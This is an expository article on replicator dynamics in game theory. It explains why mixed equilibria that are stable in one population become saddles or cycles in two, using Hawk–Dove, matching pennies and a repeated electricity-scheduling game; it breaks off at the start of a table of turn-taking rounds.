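# Replicator dynamics with one and two populations: asymmetric equilibria in repeated games

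## The replicator equation for one population and for two

Replicator dynamics are a mathematical model of how behaviour spreads through a large population. Each member follows a strategy and earns payoffs from meeting other members. A strategy's share of the population grows when its users earn more than the average and shrinks when they earn less. Biologists developed the model in the late 1970s to study fights and courtship among animals, and economists and learning researchers later adopted it.

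In the one-population model, players meet opponents from their own population, so both sides of an encounter are drawn from the same mix of strategies. In the two-population model, players meet only members of the other population, but the change in a strategy's share depends on how its payoff compares with those of other strategies in its own population. The choice of model makes no difference in some games but determines the outcome in others. Two populations can settle into a pattern in which one side takes and the other yields, while a single population can only settle on one mix of strategies for both sides.

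### Games and equilibria

A two-player game consists of a set of strategies for each player and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. If both players have the same strategies and the payoffs depend only on which strategies are played, not on who plays them, the game is symmetric and a single payoff matrix describes it. The rows are a player's own strategies, the columns are the opponent's, and each entry is the row player's payoff. Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, gives the Prisoner's Dilemma in this form. Two suspects can each stay silent or testify against the other, and the payoff is the number of years taken off the sentence. Each suspect gets 3 if both stay silent and 1 if both testify. If only one testifies, that suspect gets 5 and the other gets 0.

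A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. It is strict if any player who changes alone does worse. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both suspects to testify, and it is strict because a suspect who switched to silence would drop from a payoff of 1 to 0. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to pick each sign with probability one third. It is not strict, because a player who switches to "always rock" loses nothing as long as the opponent keeps mixing. No mixed equilibrium can be strict, because a player who mixes must get the same expected payoff from every strategy in the mix (otherwise the player would gain by shifting weight to a better one) and so can switch to any of them without loss.

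The running example here will be the Hawk–Dove game, also known as Chicken or Snowdrift. Two animals contest a territory of value V. Two doves split it peacefully, a dove gives it up to a hawk, and two hawks fight at a total cost C, larger than V, before they split it. With V = 4 and C = 6 the payoff matrix is:

| Own strategy | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

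If one animal plays Hawk and the other Dove, switching strategy alone would lower the hawk's payoff from 4 to 2, or the dove's from 0 to −1. This is therefore a strict equilibrium, and so is the same pair of strategies with the animals swapped. In the third equilibrium, both animals play Hawk with probability V/C, which is two thirds here.

In a repeated game, the same two players play such a game repeatedly and can react to what happened in earlier rounds. The discount factor, δ, is the weight of the next round relative to the present one. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 in the next round counts as 0.9 now, and a payoff of 1 in the round after that counts as 0.81. δ can also represent the probability that the game continues after each round, in which case δ = 0.9 means ten rounds on average. A player with a memory-one strategy chooses each move based only on the previous round. In tit-for-tat,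 for example, a player cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move.

The same dynamics apply to repeated games, but the rows and columns of the matrix are now rules for playing the whole game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, with silence as cooperation and δ = 0.9, two tit-for-tat players earn 3 in every round. A tit-for-tat player who meets a player who always testifies gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, a weighted average of 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 per round. The opponent gets 5 once and then 1, which averages 1.4. Two players who always testify get 1 each. The matrix therefore has the rows (3, 0.9) and (1.4, 1). Between these two rules, mutual tit-for-tat is a strict equilibrium because 3 is more than 1.4, whereas mutual silence is not an equilibrium in the one-shot game.

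### One population

Let xᵢ be the share of the population that uses strategy i, let x be the list of all the shares, and let A be the payoff matrix. The replicator equation for one population is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax]

The term (Ax)ᵢ is the expected payoff of a player who uses strategy i against a random member of the population. It is the sum of the payoffs in row i, each weighted by the share of the population using the opposing strategy. The term x·Ax is the average payoff in the population. The difference between the two terms is the growth rate of strategy i's share relative to its current size, and multiplying by xᵢ gives the rate at which the share changes. A strategy that nobody uses therefore stays unused, however well it would do, because the equation describes only selection among strategies already in use.

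Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, derived the equation from population growth. If the number nᵢ of individuals using strategy i grows at rate rᵢ, the total population N grows at the average rate r̄. By the quotient rule, the share xᵢ = nᵢ/N then changes at the rate xᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). This is the replicator equation if payoff equals growth rate, which in biology is a matter of choosing the units. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, obtain the same equation without reproduction, from players who imitate each other. Each player observes a random member of the population and, if that member's strategy earns more, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. The equation can also describe a single learner who shifts weight among several options.

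With two strategies the equation becomes simpler. If h is the share of hawks, then

dh/dt = h(1 − h)(payoff of hawks − payoff of doves)

One step by hand shows how it works. Start with h = 0.5. A hawk meets a hawk half of the time and earns 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 4 = 1.5 on average. A dove earns 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The population average is 1.25, so hawks are 0.25 above it, and their share grows at the rate 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Over a tenth of a unit of time it rises from 0.5 to about 0.5125. (Taylor and Jonker also give a formula for separate generations, which divides the change by the average payoff plus one. It takes the share from 0.5 to about 0.556 in a single generation.)

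As hawks become more common, they meet each other more often and their advantage shrinks. When the share of hawks is h, hawks earn 4 − 5h and doves earn 2 − 2h. These payoffs are equal at h = 2/3, which is a rest point, a state at which the shares stop changing. It is asymptotically stable, meaning that the population returns to it after any small disturbance, because hawks earn more than doves when h is below 2/3 and less when it is above.

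The rest point is the mixed equilibrium found earlier. Hofbauer and Sigmund list the general links between Nash equilibria and the dynamics under the name of the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point, every strict one is asymptotically stable, and every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium. The converses do not hold. For instance, a population made up entirely of doves is at rest because it has no hawks to spread, but it is not a Nash equilibrium. Here, "Nash equilibrium" means only a strategy that is a best reply to itself, which excludes the two strict equilibria of Hawk–Dove.

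That omission lowers the average payoff. At h = 2/3, four in nine encounters are fights between two hawks, and the average payoff is only 2/3. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk earns 4 and the dove earns 0, an average of 2, which is three times as much. But when members of a population meet at random, nothing ensures that each hawk meets a dove.

### Two populations

Now let x be the mix in the first population and y the mix in the second, and let members of each meet only members of the other. The game may give the two sides different payoffs, so it needs two matrices. When a player from the first population uses strategy i and one from the second uses strategy j, the first earns aᵢⱼ and the second bᵢⱼ. Hofbauer and Sigmund write the equations as

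dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay]

dyⱼ/dt = yⱼ[(Bᵀx)ⱼ − y·Bᵀx]

The superscript T swaps the rows and columns of B, so that the second population's own strategies become the rows. Some papers, such as *Stochastic evolution in populations of ideas* (Nicole, Sollich and Galla, 2018), put the player's own strategy first in both matrices and so need no T.

The important change is that each strategy earns its payoff against the other population but is compared only with strategies in its own. In the first equation, the payoffs (Ay)ᵢ come from meetings with the second population, while x·Ay averages these payoffs over the first population alone.

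The Hawk–Dove game illustrates this. Suppose that 90% of the first population are hawks but only 10% of the second. In the first population, hawks mostly meet doves and earn 4 − 5 × 0.1 = 3.5, while doves earn 2 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.8. In the second, hawks mostly meet hawks and earn 4 − 5 × 0.9 = −0.5, while doves earn 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2. Doves in the first population earn nine times as much as doves in the second, but they lose share while doves in the second gain it. This is because members copy only others in their own population, and doves earn less than hawks in the first population but more than hawks in the second. After a tenth of a unit of time, the first population is about 91.5% hawks and the second about 9.4%. They are moving toward a state in which the first population is all hawks and the second all doves.

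### Where the equations came from

The population view of equilibrium is older than either equation. Hofbauer and Sigmund point to an unpublished part of John Nash's thesis, which sketches a "mass action" interpretation of Nash equilibrium. The equations grew out of biology. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, call a strategy evolutionarily stable if a population in which everyone uses it gives no newcomer with a different strategy a higher payoff. This test is static. Taylor and Jonker developed their equation to describe how a population moves when it is not at such a strategy. Hofbauer (1979), in *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, a letter written with Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund, noted that the same equation had already appeared in work on self-organising molecules before the origin of life.

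Two-population models began with conflicts between males and females. In 1979 Taylor's *Evolutionarily stable strategies with two types of player* extended the static definition to games in which each type has its own set of strategies, with mate desertion as the example. In 1981 Schuster and Sigmund added dynamics to a game invented by Richard Dawkins, which Maynard Smith and Hofbauer describe in *The "Battle of the Sexes"* (1986). Males are faithful or philander, and females are either coy, insisting on a long courtship, or fast. A child adds 15 to each parent's payoff, raising it subtracts 20 in total, and a long courtship subtracts 3 from each partner's payoff. When most females are fast, males do better by philandering, but as philandering spreads, females do better by being coy. Coy females make faithfulness the better strategy for males, and once most males are faithful, fast females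 do best because they avoid the long courtship, so the cycle repeats. The only equilibrium is mixed, with 5/8 of males faithful and 5/6 of females coy, and in Schuster and Sigmund's equations the two populations circle around it forever without getting closer.

Maynard Smith proposed another version in 1982, which divides each population's rate of change by that population's average payoff, and in that version the same equilibrium is attracting. The results differ because the two populations generally have different average payoffs, so the division slows one population relative to the other and changes the path. In a single population, the division changes only the speed of movement along the path. Schuster and Sigmund's version has become the standard one. Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981) used it in the three-paper series *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies*, which covers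 contests within one population, contests only between two, and both kinds at once.

How well a two-population model fits depends on whether individuals can switch roles. Gaunersdorfer, Hofbauer and Sigmund (1989), in *The Dynamics of Asymmetric Games*, consider it appropriate for predator and prey or for host and parasite, but hardly for the owner of a territory and an intruder, since the same animal will be an owner one day and an intruder another.

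### Asymmetric games and asymmetric equilibria

All these examples are asymmetric games, meaning the two sides have different strategies available or different payoffs. Two populations also matter for symmetric games, because a symmetric game can have an asymmetric equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which the two players use different strategies. Hawk against Dove is the standard case. Neither animal is bigger or got there first, and the matrix is the same for both, but in the stable arrangement they behave differently. Asymmetric equilibria of symmetric games are the main subject from here on.

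Whether a game is asymmetric is independent of whether its equilibria are asymmetric. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) uses "Bach or Stravinsky" as its example of an asymmetric game. Two people want to attend a concert together. If both go to Bach, the first gets 3 and the second 2; if both go to Stravinsky, the first gets 2 and the second 3; and if they go to different concerts, both get nothing. The players' payoffs differ, but in each of the two strict equilibria they do the same thing. In Hawk–Dove, both players face the same payoffs, but in each strict equilibrium one plays Hawk and the other plays Dove.

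Suppose the strategies in the concert game are renamed "insist on one's own favourite" and "give in". Insisting against someone who gives in then earns 3, giving in to someone who insists earns 2, and every other combination earns 0, whichever player one is. The renaming makes the game symmetric and its two strict equilibria asymmetric, with one player insisting and the other giving in. For two populations, this changes only the labels. Nicole and colleagues note that the index of a strategy in either population is a simple numbering. In a single population, however, both players choose from one list of strategies, so it matters which choices count as "the same".

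Hofbauer and Sigmund set asymmetric equilibria aside at the outset, writing that for symmetric games "only symmetric pairs (x,x) of strategies are of interest." This is reasonable for the case they are introducing, where both players are interchangeable members of one population. But the restriction rests on an assumption about who meets whom, which the payoff matrix does not imply.

### The diagonal

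The exact relation between the two models takes only a few lines to derive. In a symmetric game the second population's payoffs, with its own strategies as rows, are the same as the first's, so Bᵀ = A. The two-population equations become

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay]

dyᵢ/dt = yᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ − y·Ax]

If both populations start with the same mix, their mixes stay identical, and each population evolves exactly as a single population would. When y = x, both right-hand sides become xᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax], as in the one-population equation. So if z(t) is the path of a single population from that starting mix, both equations are satisfied when both populations follow z(t). The right-hand sides are polynomials, so the equations have exactly one solution from any given start, and this must be it.

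With two strategies, the states of the two-population model form a square, with the share of hawks in the first population on the horizontal axis and the share in the second on the vertical axis. The two populations have equal shares along the diagonal from the all-dove corner to the all-hawk corner, and the one-population model is the two-population model confined to this diagonal. The mixed equilibrium lies on the diagonal, two thirds of the way up. The asymmetric equilibria are the other two corners, the points farthest from the diagonal, and no state of a single population corresponds to either of them.

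The argument holds only if the game is symmetric and the two populations start exactly alike and change at the same speed. In Bach or Stravinsky, if the strategies keep those names, two populations that both start half and half separate immediately, because Bach earns 1.5 and Stravinsky 1 in the first population, while Bach earns 1 and Stravinsky 1.5 in the second. Real populations never start exactly alike, and in Hawk–Dove even a small initial difference can grow until one population consists of hawks and the other of doves.

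## Why a mixed state can be stable in one population and unstable in two

Whether the mixed state is stable depends on whose payoff an extra hawk lowers. In a single population, hawks meet one another, so an extra hawk lowers the payoff of all hawks and the population returns to its mix. With two populations, an extra hawk on one side lowers the payoff only of hawks on the other side.

The payoffs in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (2011), a laboratory study by Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, give round numbers for working this out:

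| Own strategy | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0 | 15 |
| Dove | 3 | 9 |

These are the payoffs of the earlier Hawk–Dove game multiplied by three, plus three. Adding the same number to every payoff has no effect on the replicator equation, which depends only on differences between payoffs. Multiplying by three makes the dynamics three times as fast.

### Hawk–Dove in numbers

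If a share s of the opponents are hawks, a hawk earns 15 − 15s on average and a dove earns 9 − 6s. The hawk's advantage is therefore 6 − 9s, which is zero at s = 2/3. In a single population, s is also the population's own share of hawks, so

ds/dt = s(1 − s)(6 − 9s)

To see what happens after a small disturbance, write s = 2/3 + ε. The advantage becomes −9ε, and s(1 − s) is close to 2/9, so

dε/dt ≈ −2ε

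The eigenvalue of this rest point is −2. An eigenvalue is the rate at which a small disturbance grows (if positive) or shrinks (if negative), so here a small disturbance shrinks to about 14% of its size in one unit of time. Large disturbances also die out, as long as both strategies are present.

With two populations, each side's advantage depends on the share of hawks on the other side:

ds₁/dt = s₁(1 − s₁)(6 − 9s₂)

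ds₂/dt = s₂(1 − s₂)(6 − 9s₁)

Two thirds hawks in both populations is still a rest point. If the shares are 2/3 + ε₁ and 2/3 + ε₂, the same approximation gives

dε₁/dt ≈ −2ε₂

dε₂/dt ≈ −2ε₁

If the two disturbances are equal, each shrinks at rate 2, as in a single population. But if they are opposite, so that ε₂ = −ε₁, the equation for the first population becomes dε₁/dt ≈ +2ε₁ and the disturbance grows at rate 2. The rest point is therefore a saddle, with eigenvalue −2 along the diagonal ε₁ = ε₂ and +2 perpendicular to it.

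Any small disturbance is the sum of a part that shifts both populations equally and a part that shifts them by the same amount in opposite directions. Suppose that 70% of the first population and 68% of the second are hawks, so both are above the mixed state of two thirds. Their average is 69%, and each population is one percentage point away from it. After one unit of time, the average has nearly returned to two thirds, but the gap between the populations has grown from 2 points to about 14, with roughly 74% hawks in the first and 60% in the second.

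Players respond only to what they would gain by switching. In this game, Hawk earns 6 more than Dove against a dove, and Dove earns 3 more than Hawk against a hawk. These gains would be the same if both players received a common payoff of 3 when a hawk meets a dove, 0 when two hawks meet and −3 when two doves meet. Hofbauer and Sigmund call this kind of game a partnership game and show that the replicator dynamics climb the surface of the average common payoff. Along the diagonal, where both populations have the same share of hawks, the surface is highest at two thirds hawks, with an average payoff of 1. A single population cannot leave the diagonal, so it settles at this point. In the direction perpendicular to the diagonal, the same point is the lowest. Two populations that start slightly off the diagonal therefore move away from it, toward a corner where one population is all hawks, the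 other is all doves and the common payoff is 3.

At the corners, the eigenvalues can be read directly from the payoff matrix. When hawks in the first population meet only doves in the second, a hawk who switched would drop from 15 to 9, a loss of 6, and a dove who switched would drop from 3 to 0, a loss of 3. The eigenvalues are −6 and −3, so a few stray doves in the first population disappear at rate 6 and a few stray hawks in the second at rate 3. The full list of rest points is:

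| Share of hawks in the two populations | Eigenvalues | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 and 2/3 | −2 and +2 | saddle |
| 1 and 0 | −6 and −3 | asymptotically stable |
| 0 and 1 | −3 and −6 | asymptotically stable |
| 0 and 0 | +6 and +6 | repels in every direction |
| 1 and 1 | +3 and +3 | repels in every direction |

In both stable states, hawks earn five times as much as doves. This inequality does not destabilize either state, because a lone hawk in the dove population would earn nothing.

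Which corner the populations reach depends on where they start. Two populations with identical mixes stay identical, and paths of the equations never cross, so no path can cross the diagonal where the mixes are equal. The population that starts with more hawks therefore ends up with only hawks. Oprea and colleagues also consider a much wider class of dynamics, which assumes only that the strategy with the higher payoff gains share within each population. The saddle and the two stable corners remain, but the basins of attraction can differ. If one population starts above two thirds hawks and the other below, every rule in the class leads to the same corner. If both start on the same side of two thirds, some rules can lead to a different corner than the replicator equation does.

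### Newcomers who never meet each other

The contrast also appears in the static test for evolutionary stability, which compares newcomers with residents. Suppose every resident of a single population plays Hawk with probability 2/3. Against residents, a newcomer earns 5 whether it always plays Hawk or always plays Dove. Another resident also earns 5, so neither has an advantage in these encounters.

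The difference in stability comes from encounters with newcomers. A resident earns 1 on average against a newcomer who always plays Hawk, while another such newcomer earns 0. A resident earns 13 against a newcomer who always plays Dove, while another such newcomer earns 9. Both kinds of newcomer earn less against their own kind than residents do, so they cannot spread.

With two populations, newcomers on one side never meet each other, so this protection disappears. They earn the same as the residents, and their number can drift. Szabó and Fáth (2007) use this reasoning in *Evolutionary games on graphs* to explain Reinhard Selten's 1980 theorem that, in a contest between two distinct roles, a pair of strategies is evolutionarily stable exactly when it is a strict equilibrium. A mixed equilibrium is never strict, so it is never evolutionarily stable in such a contest.

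### Why the sign reverses in every symmetric game

Nothing in the eigenvalue calculation depends on hawks and doves. Take any symmetric game with payoff matrix A and a mixed equilibrium p that uses every strategy. Let the two populations have the mixes p + ξ and p + η, where ξ and η are small lists of deviations that each add up to zero. At p all strategies earn the same, so a small change in a population's own mix creates no payoff differences within it. Only the change in its opponents does. To a first approximation,

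dξ/dt = Lη

dη/dt = Lξ

where L is the matrix that turns a deviation among the opponents into a rate of change: (Lη)ᵢ = pᵢ[(Aη)ᵢ − p·Aη]. In a single population the opponents have the same deviation as the players, so dξ/dt = Lξ.

Now split the deviations into a shared part, σ = (ξ + η)/2, and an opposite part, ω = (ξ − η)/2. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

dσ/dt = Lσ

dω/dt = −Lω

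The shared part moves as it would in a single population, while the opposite part moves as if L were replaced by −L. A force that pulls a single population back to p therefore pushes two populations apart. In Hawk–Dove, L is the number −2.

Suppose drivers choose the left or right side of the road and earn 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. In a single population, the half-and-half state has the eigenvalue +1/2, so any small majority grows until everyone drives on the same side. In two populations, the eigenvalues are +1/2 and −1/2, so any shared leaning grows while differences between the populations shrink. The mixed state is therefore unstable in both models, and both lead to the same two conventions. The choice of model matters much less here than in Hawk–Dove because the strict equilibria lie on the diagonal, where both populations behave the same way.

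The number of populations can matter even more when a game has no strict equilibrium. Take rock-paper-scissors with 2 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In a single population, the eigenvalues at the mixed state are about −0.17 ± 0.87i. The shares rotate because of the imaginary part, and the negative real part makes them spiral inward until each choice has a share of one third. Two populations have these eigenvalues and also 0.17 ± 0.87i, so if they deviate from the mixed state in opposite directions, the deviations spiral outward. The two populations have no other rest point that could attract them, since each pure choice has a reply that beats it.

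Reversing the sign makes no difference only when all eigenvalues of L have a real part of zero. In that case, this first approximation does not determine whether the state is stable. An example is ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where the gain from a win equals the loss from a defeat.

### Why no mixed state can attract two populations

Hofbauer (1996), in *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games*, gives a short proof that covers asymmetric games as well. It replaces the share of each strategy by the logarithm of its ratio to a reference strategy. In Hawk–Dove, let u₁ be the logarithm of the ratio of hawks to doves in the first population, and u₂ the same for the second. The replicator equations then become

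du₁/dt = 6 − 9s₂

du₂/dt = 6 − 9s₁

The speed of u₁ now depends only on the second population, and the speed of u₂ only on the first. In a small square of starting states, with u₁ on the horizontal axis and u₂ on the vertical, all states at the same height have the same u₂, so they move sideways at the same speed. Rows of the square therefore slide past each other without stretching or shrinking, and columns do the same vertically. The square can become long and thin, but its area stays the same. Hofbauer compares the motion to that of a particle in an incompressible fluid.

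An asymptotically stable rest point would have to draw a neighbourhood of states into a single point, reducing the neighbourhood's area to zero. No such point can therefore exist where all strategies are in use. This argument doesn't apply at the corners because the logarithms become infinite there, so a region of states can keep moving toward a corner forever without losing area.

In a single population, the corresponding equation is du/dt = 6 − 9s. A state with more hawks has a higher u and a lower du/dt, so states that start apart move closer together. This happens because the population affects itself. Two populations that meet only each other lack this effect.

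With more strategies, the same argument works with several logarithms for each population. Hofbauer credits Ethan Akin with discovering that volume is preserved, which Akin noted in *Coevolutionary Instability of Mixed Nash Solutions* (Eshel and Akin, 1983). Hofbauer and Sigmund give a stronger statement, that a rest point of the two-population equations is asymptotically stable if and only if it is a strict equilibrium.

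One half of this follows from the corner calculation above. At a strict equilibrium every unused strategy earns less than the one in use, so small numbers of newcomers die out. The other half takes three cases:

- If both populations are mixed, consider only the strategies in use. The volume argument applies to this smaller game, so the state cannot attract even the nearby states that use the same strategies.
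- If one population is mixed and the other uses a single strategy, all strategies in the mix must earn the same against that one opponent. They would still do so in any other proportions, so the neighbouring mixes are rest points too and there is no force back to the original one.
- If each population uses a single strategy but the equilibrium is not strict, some unused strategy earns just as much as the one in use. A few newcomers with that strategy can stay indefinitely. (If the state is not an equilibrium at all, some unused strategy earns more, and its users spread.)

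Ritzberger and Weibull (1993), in *Evolutionary Selection in Normal Form Games*, treat it as known that virtually only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable under a class of dynamics that includes the replicator equation. They ask which groups of strategies are stable as a group, meaning that the populations return to the group after a small disturbance but may keep moving within it. In the published version, *Evolutionary Selection in Normal–Form Games* (1995), they characterise these groups and show that each contains Nash equilibria that survive small changes to the game.

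The stability of sets of rest points matters in repeated games because strict equilibria are harder to find when two rules can differ only in how they respond to moves that never occur. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual tit-for-tat is strict if the only alternative is always to testify, but not if "always stay silent" is also available, because unconditional silence earns as much against tit-for-tat. The set of all states in which both sides stay silent is not asymptotically stable either. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that a set of rest points is asymptotically stable only if all its points are equilibria and switching to an equally good reply never leads out of it. Here such a switch can lead to tit-for-tat on one side and unconditional silence on the other, which is not an equilibrium because the tit-for-tat player would do better by testifying.

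### What happens instead of convergence

Some games have no strict equilibrium, so two populations have no single state that attracts them. The simplest is matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players show heads half of the time. If x and y are the shares of heads in the two populations, the replicator equations are

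dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4y − 2)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2 − 4x)

When most of the second population shows heads, heads spreads in the first. Tails then becomes the better choice in the second population, and once it is common there, tails spreads in the first population too. Heads then becomes the better choice in the second, and the cycle repeats. If x and y are the shares of heads in the two populations, the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant along each path, so the populations move in closed loops around the equilibrium. Close to the equilibrium, one loop takes about 6.3 units of time. The equilibrium is stable only in the weak sense that nearby paths stay nearby without approaching it. The share of heads in each population averages exactly one half over a full loop, so averages alone cannot distinguish this cycling from equilibrium play.

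*Evolution via imitation among like-minded individuals* (2013) notes that when each population has two strategies, a mixed equilibrium that is an isolated rest point is either a saddle or surrounded by closed loops. This is because every two-strategy game with such an equilibrium can be rescaled into either a partnership game like Hawk–Dove or a zero-sum game like matching pennies. *Evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (2024) uses this classification.

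Paths in larger zero-sum games need not form closed loops, but if there is an equilibrium in which every strategy is in use, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point again and again. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) proves this for rescaled zero-sum games among any number of players who meet in pairs. This happens because the paths stay away from the edges and the flow preserves volume. Single populations can behave this way too, but only in special games. According to *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (2019), the flow for a single population preserves volume only if the game is equivalent to a zero-sum one, whereas the flow for two populations does so in every game.

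Outside the zero-sum class, mixed equilibria with three or more strategies per population are usually unstable even if their eigenvalues are purely imaginary. Hofbauer shows this for three strategies and warns that the movement away can be very slow, so the equilibrium may look stable in a short simulation. Standard numerical methods also introduce errors because they do not preserve volume. Hofbauer recommends updating the two populations in turn, with each responding to the other's latest mix.

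The prediction that two Hawk–Dove populations leave the mixed state depends far less on the exact equation than the prediction that matching-pennies populations circle forever. Maynard Smith's version, which divides by average payoff, turns the loops of zero-sum games into inward spirals, and other modifications turn them into outward ones. The Hawk–Dove saddle, by contrast, persists even if the two populations change at m₁ and m₂ times their normal speeds. Disturbances then follow dε₁/dt ≈ −2m₁ε₂ and dε₂/dt ≈ −2m₂ε₁, with eigenvalues ±2√(m₁m₂), one of which is positive whatever the speeds. Hofbauer shows more generally that such changes only multiply the eigenvalues of a mixed equilibrium by a common factor.

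A mixed state can be stable in two populations if each population's payoffs also depend directly on its own composition. Galla (2006), in *Two-population replicator dynamics and number of Nash equilibria in random matrix games*, subtracts from each strategy's payoff an amount proportional to the strategy's share of its own population. In large random games, a sufficiently strong penalty produces a single stable mixed state. The required strength grows with the correlation between the two sides' payoffs and falls to zero for zero-sum games. This does not contradict the volume theorem, because the theorem assumes that payoffs depend only on the other population.

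Failure to converge is common in games with many strategies. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, simulated two-population replicator dynamics and five other learning rules in 1,000 random games with 20 strategies per player, starting each game from 100 different states. They compared the results with each game's best-reply cycles, the loops that players can enter when each keeps choosing the best reply to the other's last move. The larger these cycles were relative to the pure equilibria, the more often learning failed to converge. Such cycles are common in competitive games. With 10 strategies per player and a correlation of −0.7 between the players' payoffs, only 2.7% of random games have none. Real games are not random, so these figures do not measure how often real populations fail to converge. They do show that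 having a strict equilibrium that the dynamics can reach is a special feature of a game like Hawk–Dove.

### Finding equilibria with one-population games

Describing the state of two populations with three strategies each takes four numbers, too many for an ordinary plot. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2017), in *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games*, propose treating each of an asymmetric game's two payoff matrices as a symmetric game played within a single population. With three strategies, the state of each of these "counterpart games" can be plotted in a triangle.

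The concert game shows how the method works. The first player's payoffs are 3 if both go to Bach and 2 if both go to Stravinsky. As a one-population game, this matrix has a mixed equilibrium with two fifths at Bach, because 3 × 2/5 equals 2 × 3/5. The second player's payoffs, 2 for Bach and 3 for Stravinsky, give three fifths at Bach. In the mixed equilibrium of the original game, each population's mix comes from the other's payoffs, so the first population goes to Bach with probability three fifths and the second with probability two fifths.

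This exchange occurs because the second population's mix in a mixed equilibrium must make the first population indifferent between its strategies. That condition depends only on the first population's payoffs and the second population's mix, so it also makes this mix an equilibrium against itself in the first counterpart game. Tuyls and colleagues prove that the correspondence holds in both directions whenever the two populations use strategies with the same numbers in their lists.

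The restriction on numbering excludes exactly the asymmetric equilibria of Hawk–Dove. Both counterpart games are single-population Hawk–Dove, which yields only the state with two thirds hawks. Finding the other equilibria requires renumbering the second player's strategies so that Dove comes first. The first counterpart game then has the rows (15, 0) and (9, 3). This is a coordination game with two strict equilibria, which correspond to Hawk against Dove and Dove against Hawk. For larger games, Tuyls and colleagues propose checking every renumbering, of which there are 6 for three strategies, 24 for four and 120 for five. If one player has fewer strategies than the other, they give that player a dummy strategy that always does worse.

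The method locates equilibria, but the dynamics of a counterpart game are not those of the two populations. With the original numbering, the counterpart game moves to two thirds hawks from every mixed start. After the renumbering, the same equilibrium is the unstable point between two conventions. In the two-population game it is a saddle under either numbering. So whether a mixed equilibrium looks stable in a counterpart game can depend on how the strategies are numbered. However, Tuyls and colleagues prove that an equilibrium that is strict in both counterpart games is asymptotically stable in the original game.

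They acknowledge that their analysis does not show the dynamics of the asymmetric game itself. They also write that the two-population equations for a symmetric game reduce to the one-population model, but this is true only on the diagonal.

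## Turn-taking in a repeated game: what each model finds

Hawk–Dove has asymmetric equilibria even in a single round. Repetition can also create an asymmetric equilibrium in a game that has none, because players who keep meeting can take turns. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes the Battle of the Exes, a game in which two players earn nothing if they choose the same option and unequal amounts if they choose different ones. Taking turns at the better option is then both efficient and fair. But one player has to go first, and the one-population and two-population models treat this differently.

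*Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) studies turn-taking among households that run appliances when electricity is cheap. Its simplified game is small enough to solve by hand under both models.

### The scheduling game

Electricity costs more when many people use it at once, so if every household runs its appliances at its favourite time, they all pay more. In simulations with six consumers who each learned a schedule independently, the highest cost was more than double the highest cost under a centrally planned schedule.

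Perera and colleagues illustrate the problem with two identical consumers. Each wants to run one 5-kilowatt appliance for ten hours, starting in slot 2. If only one runs at a time, electricity costs $5 per kilowatt-hour and each pays $250. If both run at once, the price rises to $10 and each pays $500. If one starts ten hours later, at an inconvenience worth $30 per hour, that consumer's total cost would be $550, made up of $250 for electricity and $300 for the delay, while the other's would be $250. Their combined cost would fall from $1,000 to $800, but the one who waited would be $50 worse off than if both had run at once.

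The general version has two choices, the preferred time (P) and Away (A). The entries are a player's own costs, so lower is better:

| Own choice | other chooses P | other chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 |
| A | 1 + p | 2 + p |

The number p measures how inconvenient it is to move. The dollar example fits the table exactly with p = 0.2, if a cost of 0 stands for $250 and each additional unit of cost adds $250.

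In a single round, choosing P rather than A leaves a player better off by p if the other player chooses P, and by 2 + p if the other chooses A. For any positive p, the only equilibrium is therefore for both players to choose P. Because p is less than 1, this equilibrium is wasteful. Two players who choose P lose 2 in total, whereas a player who chooses P and one who chooses A lose 1 + p in total.

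Repeating the game for a known number of rounds doesn't produce turn-taking. Nobody has a reason to go Away in the last round, so nobody can expect a reward for going Away in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Perera and colleagues therefore let the game continue indefinitely with discount factor δ. If δ is high enough, a very large range of outcomes can be equilibria, including some in which both players do better than by always choosing P. There are infinitely many possible strategies, so the researchers look only at memory-one strategies that react to the opponent's last move.

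### Three rules and what they cost

A three-letter code describes each rule. The first letter is the opening move, the second is the reply if the opponent has just played P, and the third is the reply if the opponent has just played A. With two possibilities for each letter there are eight rules, of which three matter most:

- PPP always chooses the preferred time.
- PPA starts with P and then copies the opponent's last move.
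- APA starts with A and then copies the opponent's last move.

APA is tit-for-tat, with Away as the cooperative move, and PPA is the same rule with a selfish opening. When they meet, they take turns. With p = 0.5, the first rounds look like this:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
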